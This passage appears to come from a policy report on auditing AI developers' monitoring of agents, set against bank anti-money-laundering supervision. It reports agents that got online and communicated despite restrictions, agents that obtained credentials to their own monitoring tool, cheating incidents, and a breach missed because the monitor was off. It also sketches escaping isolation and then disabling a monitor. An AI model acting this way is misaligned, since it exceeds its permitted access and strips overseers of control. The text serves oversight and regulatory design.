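A company will be tempted to improve any figure that matters to it without improving the control behind it. It could raise its coverage by labelling jobs as having no tools, or shorten its response times by classing fewer alerts as severe. Labels can also be wrong when everyone is honest. OpenAI gave many of the agents in its May and June training runs neither internet access nor permission to communicate, but they found ways to get online and to communicate. Outsiders should therefore sample jobs from the compute records, including some that the company considers exempt, and check what the agents in them could reach. They should also reread a sample of the alerts that staff rated as minor.

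The need for secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing the file than against compiling it. A map of every route out of a research environment would help an attacker, and a future model might learn from it, but a regulator can read it in a secure room. The public could still see the share of tool-using work that was monitored, the hours the monitor was off, the number of severe alerts and the time staff took to respond. None of these figures would help anyone break in. A company can also publish a detailed chronology while withholding names, as OpenAI did in its technical report, which calls one affected service only "Organization 1".

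### Rare events and the limits of the banking comparison

A large bank investigates tens of thousands of alerts a year, so its supervisor can estimate error rates from real cases. AI developers have had few serious breaches, so we can't infer much from three months without one. Near misses can provide some of the missing data. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents cheated or overstepped their limits, including 24 from public sources. Of those, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference probably reflects which company writes up its incidents more than whose models behave worst.

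For each of the 80 or more incidents in California's complaint, OpenAI could establish whether the monitor covered the workload, whether it raised an alert and how long staff took to act. Those findings would replace the invented figures in the formula with real ones. The result would still be too favourable, because the list leaves out any incident that nobody noticed.

The banking comparison is weakest for rare and very severe harms. A bank's monitoring can miss many suspicious payments and still be worthwhile, since every case it catches helps the police. An average detection rate is much less reassuring when a single missed event could cause a disaster. If ten dangerous events occur in a year and a company has a 68% chance of stopping each one, independently, its chance of stopping all ten is about 2%. It would need to stop each with a probability of about 99.5% to have a 95% chance of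 stopping all ten. Demonstrating that would take roughly 600 random tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble events that nobody has seen yet.

OpenAI's agents were running on the company's own computers and obtained credentials for the tool that was supposed to monitor them. Money launderers, by contrast, work from outside a bank's monitoring system and may guess its thresholds, but they usually can't edit its software. The agents' access undermines the usual argument for several layers of protection, which assumes that the layers fail independently. If isolation fails 5% of the time and monitoring fails 32% of the time, independent failures would coincide in only 1.6% of cases. But if an agent escapes its environment and then disables the monitor, the first failure causes the second. Testers should therefore attack the layers together, assuming that one has already failed.

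The time available to respond also differs. An American bank generally has 30 days to report suspicious activity, and a supervisor can order it to search its old records if it missed something. An agent can do its damage in minutes, and searching old records can't reverse permanent harm. A regulator can't wait for three months of logs before deciding whether the most dangerous work may start. It would first have to rely on design evidence and on attacks against the safeguards with less capable models, then allow the work to expand in steps as operating evidence accumulates.

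These limits affect how much confidence a regulator can place in a good result, but they matter less for a bad one. The July breach went unnoticed because OpenAI's monitor was not running on its evaluation jobs, and comparing those jobs with the monitoring logs would have shown this without any statistics.
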